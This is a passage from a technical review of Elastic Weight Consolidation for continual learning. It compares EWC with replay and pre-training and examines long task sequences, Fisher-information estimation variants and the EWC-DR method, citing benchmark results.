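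Replay also takes extra computation. In the 2022 comparison, half the examples in each training step came from old tasks, so the network processed twice as many examples per step. But EWC needs extra computation too. Van de Ven and colleagues left it out of a test on a stream of digits that changed gradually, with no sharp boundaries between tasks, because recalculating the importances every 100 steps would have taken too much computation. They did test synaptic intelligence, a similar penalty that estimates importance during training. It scored 42.72% in the class-incremental setting, compared with 43.06% with no protection and 93.94% for replay with 1,000 stored images.

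Replay also seems to have an advantage outside image classification. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), EWC reduced forgetting in an agent that learned control tasks in sequence, but the agent still lost performance on old tasks, and changing EWC's settings made little difference. Another agent, trained with a different algorithm that uses a replay buffer by default, benefited from that buffer. Because the algorithms differ, this is only indirect evidence that replay works better than EWC.

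### Adding EWC to stored examples

Combining EWC with replay might offer the benefits of both, since EWC protects weights and replay supplies the missing comparisons. Masana and colleagues tested the combination on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-32, a standard image network, trained from scratch. They chose the penalty strength without using data from other tasks. For each new task, they started with a very strong penalty and halved it until the network reached at least 80% of the accuracy that unprotected training achieved on that task.

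In the class-incremental setting, with ten tasks of ten classes and 2,000 stored examples, final accuracy was 37.9% with replay alone and 28.1% with replay plus EWC. EWC's penalty likely limits the weight changes that replay uses to separate old classes from new ones.

The result reversed when the first task contained 50 classes and ten further tasks added five classes each. Replay alone then scored 39.0%, and replay with EWC scored 42.9%. The larger first task had probably taught the network features that also suited the later classes, so there was less need to change them. Results from a network that froze everything except its output layer after the first task support this explanation. With stored examples, it scored only 11.3% when the first task had ten classes, but 39.8% when it had 50.

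EWC therefore looks better in experiments that start with a large task. Magistri, Trinci and colleagues (2025) point out in *EFC++* that tests of methods without stored examples usually put 40% or 50% of the classes in the first task. They argue that this rewards methods for keeping the network stable and hides how poorly those methods learn when the first task is small.

### Starting from a pre-trained network

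Pre-training takes the idea of a large first task further. It may explain part of EWC's success in the 2022 comparison, where EWC reached 76.34% with pre-trained, frozen convolutional layers. When Masana and colleagues trained the whole network from scratch, EWC reached only 56.7% in the task-incremental setting on CIFAR-100, compared with 76.6% for LwF. They also chose the penalty strength differently, so pre-training may not explain all of the drop in EWC's accuracy.

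Smith and colleagues tested pre-training more directly, on class-incremental CIFAR-100 without any stored examples. EWC alone scored about 7%, slightly below the sequential baseline. They then changed the classification loss so that it scored each class separately, which reduces the bias towards new classes, and added a loss like LwF's that preserves the network's old predictions. All the scores below include both changes:

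| Added penalty | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2 | 26.6 |
| EWC | 22.7 | 31.1 |
| Uniform penalty | 21.6 | 35.6 |

Without pre-training, EWC reduced forgetting but made new tasks so much harder to learn that overall accuracy fell. With pre-training, EWC raised accuracy, because the network already had useful features for the new classes and could learn them with smaller changes to its weights. The pre-trained network with EWC also beat replay of 2,000 stored images, 32.5% to 24.0%, but the replay network had no pre-training, so this doesn't show that EWC is the better method.

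The uniform penalty's lead over EWC is surprising, because Kirkpatrick and colleagues had found that such a penalty kept the network from learning new tasks. The gap was larger in another test, on a vision transformer (a type of image network) pre-trained on ImageNet. The researchers let only some of its weights change as it learned 200 classes of cartoons, graffiti and other unusual images in ten tasks. The uniform penalty reached 76.06%, close to the joint baseline's 77.13%, while EWC reached 64.66%. Smith and colleagues think the uniform penalty did better because it protects the pre-trained weights from the start. EWC has no importance estimates until the first task is over, and by then training may have damaged features that later tasks need.

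Still, 64.66% over 200 classes is far better than the collapsed accuracy on Split MNIST. Most of the improvement came from the output layer. The unprotected network scored 10.12% with an ordinary output layer and 48.93% with one used in other continual learning methods. EWC added another 16 points. Standard EWC can therefore help with class-incremental learning when the network starts with good features and something else limits the bias towards new classes.

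Pre-training does not guarantee this. Liu and Chang trained a pre-trained vision-language model on four image-and-text reasoning tasks in turn. In one of them, NLVR2, the model judges whether a sentence is true of a pair of photographs. By the end, the model trained with standard EWC had lost 90.66% of the accuracy it had gained from training on NLVR2. With their corrected importance estimate, it lost 27.48%.

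*MSSR* (2026) argues that replay is more practical than a weight penalty for large language models, because the penalty needs reliable importance estimates for billions of weights, while replay only changes the training data. How much replay helps varies widely. In *Continual-learning for Modelling Low-Resource Languages from Large Language Models* (2026), small trainable modules called adapters learned one language after another. Replay raised average accuracy from 62.31% to 89.55% for English, French and then Spanish, but only from 88.60% to 89.86% for English, Thai and then Korean, because there was little forgetting to prevent.

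## Long task sequences and errors in judging which weights matter

The usual benchmarks for EWC have five or ten tasks, but a system that keeps learning in everyday use could face hundreds of tasks. Over a long sequence, how EWC combines the penalties for old tasks matters, and errors in its estimates of each weight's importance can do more damage.

### One penalty per task or one for all

In the original method, every old task has its own penalty, centred on the weights the network had when it finished that task. Ferenc Huszár argued in 2018 that this counts early tasks more than once. While the network learned task B, the penalty for task A already influenced where the weights ended up, so the weights after B are a compromise between the two tasks. Huszár's version therefore needs only one penalty, centred on the latest weights, with the importances added together:

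$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i\left(F_i^{A}+F_i^{B}\right)\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{*B}\right)^2$$

In an example with one weight θ, the loss is ½θ² on task A and ½(θ − 2)² on task B, and both importances and λ are 1. While learning B, EWC reaches θ = 1, which minimises the combined loss on the two tasks. When a third task arrives, keeping a separate penalty for each earlier task adds ½θ² + ½(θ − 1)² to the loss. This sum is lowest at θ = 0.5, so it pulls the weight back towards A. A single penalty centred on the latest weight, with the two importances added together, is (θ − 1)², which is lowest at θ = 1.

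Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their penalty was empirically valid. But keeping a separate penalty for each old task also requires storing two numbers per weight for every one of those tasks. In *Continuous Learning in Single-Incremental-Task Scenarios*, Maltoni and Lomonaco (2018) considered this impractical for long sequences and used a single penalty.

Online EWC, which Schwarz and colleagues proposed in 2018, also has one penalty but lets old importances decay. Raghunathan, Metzner and colleagues (2026), in *NORACL*, use this form:

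$$\tilde F^{(t)}=\alpha\,\tilde F^{(t-1)}+(1-\alpha)\,F^{(t)}$$

Here $F^{(t)}$ is the importance measured on task *t* alone. With their α of 0.9, a task's contribution shrinks by a tenth with each later task, falling to 35% of its original value after ten. This weakens protection for old tasks but leaves the network more room to learn new ones. Online EWC beat standard EWC in all 18 of Liu and Chang's class-incremental tests, though in the closest case by only 6.34% to 5.28%.

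### Why protection gets worse with more tasks

The Fisher values describe the network only as it was when EWC measured them. If a hidden unit outputs zero for every image in task A, small changes to its weights do not affect the answers, so EWC assigns those weights zero importance. Later tasks can change them freely until the unit starts responding to A's images and disrupts the old answers. EWC cannot remeasure their importance at the new weights because the data for A are gone.

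Even accurate importances leave less and less room for learning. Raghunathan and colleagues show this in a simple case, following steps from the original EWC paper. A network has *M* hidden units with fixed random incoming weights, and only its output weights *W* learn. Each task consists of one random pattern and a random binary label *y*, and training minimises the squared error. The hidden activity *x* has a squared length of about 1. Each task adds an importance of 1/*M* to every weight and nothing decays, so by task *t* every importance has reached *t*/*M*. The network then minimises

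$$\tfrac12\left[(Wx-y)^2+\tfrac{t}{M}\,\lVert W-W_{\text{old}}\rVert^2\right]$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$W=W_{\text{old}}+\frac{(y-W_{\text{old}}\,x)\,x^{\top}}{1+t/M}$$

The penalty reduces the share of the error on the new pattern that this step removes from nearly all of it to *M*/(*M* + *t*). A network with 1,000 hidden units (*M* = 1,000) removes 99% of the error on the 10th task (*t* = 10), half on the 1,000th and a tenth on the 9,000th. Once *t* is much larger than *M*, the fraction is close to *M*/*t*, a power-law decay.

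These assumptions are harsher than real conditions. Random patterns have nothing in common, so learning one never helps with another, and equal importances leave no weight free to change. Real tasks overlap, and a few weights usually matter far more than the rest. The derivation also doesn't cover online EWC, because its decaying average of importances levels off instead of growing without limit.

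Large importances can also make training unstable. In plain gradient descent with learning rate η, the penalty moves a weight back towards its old value by ηλ*F* times its distance from that value. Leaving aside the new task's own gradient, each step therefore multiplies the distance by 1 − ηλ*F*. If ηλ*F* is 1.5, a distance of 1 becomes −0.5, then 0.25, then −0.125: the weight overshoots but settles. If ηλ*F* is 2.5, the distance becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then −3.375, and it keeps growing. Overshoot begins above 1 and divergence above 2. (Optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's steps, so these exact limits don't apply to them.)

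When EWC sums each weight's importance over tasks, the total can only rise, so a penalty strength λ that works on the third task may ruin training on the tenth. Lowering λ to suit the few largest importances leaves weights of middling importance with too little protection. Maltoni and Lomonaco instead averaged the importances over tasks and capped them, at 0.001 in one network. The cap allowed a larger λ, even though only about one weight in a thousand had reached it after three rounds of training.

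### Accuracy over longer sequences

Maltoni and Lomonaco tested this modified EWC on CORe50, a set of images of 50 objects. The networks learned ten objects in the first batch and five in each of the next eight, and had to choose among all 50 at test time. CaffeNet, an older image network, stopped improving after five or six batches, while the deeper GoogLeNet kept learning fairly well. CaffeNet has large fully connected layers near its output, and their weights matter to every task. Removing those layers raised EWC's accuracy by a few points, even though it made the network less powerful.

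Online EWC scored much higher in larger networks in Raghunathan and colleagues' experiments on Permuted MNIST, where the network received no information about which shuffling had been applied. After ten tasks, it scored 44.0% in a network with about 12,700 weights, 60.3% with twice as many and 76.0% with four times as many. Van de Ven and Tolias had reached 94% on ten shufflings with a far larger network.

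Accuracy fell much further over a longer sequence. A two-layer network with 54,900 weights scored 73.3% after ten tasks, but a slightly larger one scored below 48% after 50. Raghunathan and colleagues' method, NORACL, adds hidden units with zero importance when the existing ones fill up. It scored about 48% after the 50 tasks, higher than the fixed network that started at NORACL's final size. This result supports the idea that EWC runs out of free weights.

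Larger networks do not always improve accuracy, though. On Split MNIST, networks of all three sizes scored between 70% and 73%. On CIFAR-10, with features from a pre-trained network, online EWC stayed at about 85% when the number of weights increased from 82,200 to 1.5 million.

*Batch Model Consolidation*, by Fostiropoulos, Zhu and Itti, uses the longest varied sequence, 71 image datasets. The researchers trained a small network on each dataset in turn, using features from a pre-trained model, and withheld the task's identity at test time. Online EWC scored 2.1%, the same as unprotected training. Simple replay scored 41.4%, and separate training on each task averaged 89.3%. Where possible, the researchers took each method's settings from its original paper, which may have hurt EWC because the right λ depends heavily on how a program calculates the importances.

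### Confident answers and vanishing importance

Liu and Chang trace much of EWC's trouble to the importance estimate itself. For a weight that connects a hidden activity *h* to the output for class *k*, they give the importance as

$$F=\mathbb{E}\left[(p_k-y_k)^2\,h^2\right]$$

where $p_k-y_k$ is the same prediction error as in Farquhar and Gal's analysis. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, the first factor is (0.99 − 1)² = 0.0001. At a probability of 0.70 it is 0.09, which is 900 times as large. Gradients in earlier layers pass through the same difference, so importances shrink there too.

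EWC measures each weight's importance on the training data at the end of a task, when the network is confident in most of its answers. Confident answers produce small importance values, so the better the network has learned a task, the less EWC protects it. With such small values, only a very large λ produces a noticeable penalty, which is probably why van de Ven and Tolias needed penalty strengths orders of magnitude above the usual ones.

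A larger λ solves the problem only if all importances shrink by the same factor. Within a task, the few hard images dominate the average, so weights that matter only to easy images get little protection. Across tasks, a λ large enough to protect an easy task may be so large for a hard one that it prevents the network from learning anything new or makes training diverge.

The 900-fold difference also depends on a shortcut in Liu and Chang's formula, which uses only the correct label for each image. The definition of the Fisher information averages over all possible labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities. That average changes the first factor to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.0099 at a probability of 0.99 and 0.21 at 0.70. Importance still falls as confidence rises, but the difference is 21-fold.

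### Five ways to compute the Fisher information

The original paper did not specify how to compute the Fisher information, and programmers have filled the gap differently. Van de Ven compared five versions:

- Exact: for every training image, square the gradient for each possible class and weight it by the network's probability for that class.
- Exact on 500 images: the same calculation on a random subset.
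- Sampled: use one class per image, drawn according to the network's probabilities.
- Empirical: use only the correct class.
- Batched: add up the gradients for the correct classes over 128 images, then square the sum.

The batched version probably exists because it runs fast in PyTorch, a common programming framework. But it sums the gradients before squaring them, so they can cancel. If two images have gradients of 0.1 and −0.1 for some weight, the average of the squared gradients is 0.01, while the square of their sum is zero. Two popular continual learning libraries, Avalanche and PyCIL, use the batched version, so van de Ven thinks it is probably the most common one in published results.

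Van de Ven tested all five versions in the task-incremental setting, with 30 runs and the best λ for each. On Split CIFAR-10, which divides ten classes of small photographs into five pairs, the network learned without pre-training.

| Version | Split MNIST, % | Split CIFAR-10, % | Training time on CIFAR-10, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 99.12 | 84.91 | 972 |
| Exact on 500 images | 98.93 | 84.57 | 668 |
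| Sampled | 99.12 | 83.77 | 817 |
| Empirical | 99.12 | 83.28 | 817 |
| Batched | 99.11 | 83.38 | 667 |
| No protection | 85.41 | 69.53 | 627 |

On Split MNIST, the best scores were practically the same, but the batched version needed a λ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Copying λ from a paper that used another version could therefore leave EWC with almost no penalty. On Split CIFAR-10, the exact calculation beat the batched one by 1.5 points. Van de Ven calls the difference significant, but each score has a standard error of about 0.65 points, so the evidence is modest. Every version closed most of the gap between unprotected training and the best score. When computing power is limited, van de Ven recommends the exact calculation on fewer images, which took no longer than the batched version.

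Li, Dangel and colleagues (2025), in *Fishers for Free?*, tried an even cheaper estimate. The Adam optimiser already keeps a running average of squared batch gradients for every weight, and they used it in place of the Fisher values. In the task-incremental setting it worked about as well:

| Benchmark | Fisher, % | Adam's average, % | No protection, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | 99.59 | 98.59 | 95.93 |
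| Permuted MNIST | 94.55 | 94.47 | 78.17 |
| Split CIFAR-100 | 75.96 | 75.30 | 61.82 |

The paper describes the substitute as slightly better, but its accuracy is up to one percentage point lower in these figures. The substitute saved about 21 minutes of computation on Split CIFAR-100 and more than four hours on Permuted MNIST, but it had to be scaled correctly. With the λ meant for the Fisher values and no rescaling, accuracy on Split CIFAR-100 dropped to 61.53%, no better than with no protection.

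Li and colleagues compared their substitute with the empirical Fisher, not the exact one, so their result is compatible with van de Ven's. In both studies' task-incremental results, the crude estimates performed nearly equally well when λ was suited to each. On class-incremental Permuted MNIST, however, Adam's average scored 29.64%, far below the 48.25% with Fisher values and the 46.73% with no protection.

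### Reversing the network's scores

Liu and Chang's method, EWC Done Right (EWC-DR), changes one step of the importance calculation. A classifier produces a score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. After training on a task, EWC-DR flips the sign of every logit before this conversion, then computes and squares the gradients as standard EWC does. It uses the flipped logits only to calculate importances, so the network's answers don't change.

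With two classes, a probability of 0.99 for the correct class becomes 0.01 after the flip, and the first factor in the importance is (1 − 0.01)² = 0.98. A probability of 0.70 becomes 0.30, which gives 0.49. The confident answer now counts twice as much as the unsure one, whereas before the flip it counted about 1/900 as much. The result is no longer the Fisher information, so the Bayesian argument for EWC doesn't carry over. With two classes, the wrong class also gets as large a value as the correct one. The correct class gets a larger value only when several wrong classes share the reversed probability.

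Liu and Chang tested the change in the class-incremental setting, using an 18-layer image network trained from scratch, without stored examples. In one arrangement, the first task contained 40% or 50% of the classes, and in the other, all tasks were the same size. ImageNet-Subset has 100 classes and Tiny-ImageNet has 200. The table gives final accuracy in per cent. For the arrangement with a large first task, the number of tasks excludes that task.

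| Data | Method | Large first task: 5 | 10 | 20 | Equal tasks: 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 14.61 | 11.53 | 6.20 | 17.80 | 10.62 | 5.48 |
| | EWC-DR | 50.23 | 44.88 | 35.86 | 46.89 | 29.41 | 18.00 |
| ImageNet-Subset | EWC | 11.44 | 5.76 | 3.73 | 20.78 | 10.60 | 5.28 |
| | EWC-DR | 66.18 | 58.94 | 43.43 | 54.80 | 35.02 | 17.17 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | EWC | 9.74 | 7.00 | 4.56 | 20.15 | 11.42 | 5.34 |
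| | EWC-DR | 38.24 | 31.43 | 23.64 | 28.67 | 21.46 | 12.09 |

The paper reports a maximum gain of 53.18%, meaning percentage points (58.94 minus 5.76). The largest gain in the table is slightly higher, at 54.74 points. With equal tasks, the gains range from 7 to 34 points.

On the four image-and-text tasks, EWC-DR raised average accuracy at the end of training from EWC's 42.99% to 52.59%. Accuracy on NLVR2, a true-or-false task, rose from 52.13%, barely above guessing, to 66.51%. Accuracy on VQAv2, the first task, which was question answering, rose from 18.70% to 33.61%, only half of the 67.72% the model had scored just after learning it. EWC and EWC-DR learned new tasks equally well.

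Part of the improvement may come from a stronger penalty. Liu and Chang report that, for images of one CIFAR-100 class, the output weights for that class had a total importance of 0.219 under standard EWC and 41.38 under EWC-DR. At the same λ, EWC-DR therefore penalizes changes to those weights about 190 times as strongly. They tuned λ for EWC-DR, which worked best at 10,000 to 20,000, but don't report tuning it for standard EWC. They also built their tests on PyCIL, so standard EWC probably used the batched calculation.

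A stronger penalty probably doesn't fully explain EWC-DR's better results. Van de Ven and colleagues tried a wide range of penalty strengths (λ) on class-incremental Split CIFAR-100, and EWC still reached only 8.24% accuracy. Liu and Chang tested memory aware synapses, a related method that measures how much each weight affects the size of the network's outputs. For the same CIFAR-100 images, this method gave the output weights a higher total importance than EWC-DR did (77 against 67 over five classes), but the importance was less concentrated on the correct class. It scored lower than EWC-DR in all 18 tests.

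### What better importances can and cannot fix

These results weaken the view that weight penalties fail at class-incremental learning because the network never trains on old and new classes together. On ImageNet-Subset, EWC-DR scored 58.94% after a first task of 50 classes and ten more tasks of five classes each. A network that remembered the first 50 classes perfectly and learned nothing else would score 50%, so EWC-DR must have learned some new classes and distinguished them from old ones without training on both together.

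Standard EWC's importance estimates thus seem to be a major cause of its collapse. When EWC assigns near-zero importance to the output weights for old classes, training on new classes can lower the old classes' scores with almost no penalty, which would produce the bias towards new classes. Liu and Chang did not test this link directly.

But accuracy may still be limited because the model doesn't train on classes from different tasks together. When CIFAR-100 is split into five equal tasks, each class trains alongside 19 of the other 99. With 20 tasks, it trains alongside only four, and EWC-DR's accuracy falls from 46.89% to 18.00%. Accumulated penalties could cause a similar drop, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

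Liu and Chang's only comparison of EWC-DR with replay used CIFAR-100 with a large first task. The replay method, iCaRL, stored 20 images of each old class, or 4% of the training images. EWC-DR's accuracy, averaged over all stages of training, was 63.75%, 60.94% and 53.45% with 5, 10 and 20 further tasks, while the better version of iCaRL averaged 58.56%, 54.19% and 50.51%. This comparison favours weight penalties because the first task is large and the average includes accuracy right after that task, before any forgetting.

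EWC-DR's final accuracy can be roughly compared with Masana and colleagues' replay results, which used the same divisions of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 stored images, also 20 per class. With a first task of 50 classes followed by ten tasks of five, EWC-DR reaches 44.88% and replay 39.0%. With ten equal tasks, EWC-DR reaches 29.41% and replay 37.9%. The two groups used different networks, so the size of these gaps is uncertain, but EWC-DR's lead over replay seems to depend on the large first task.
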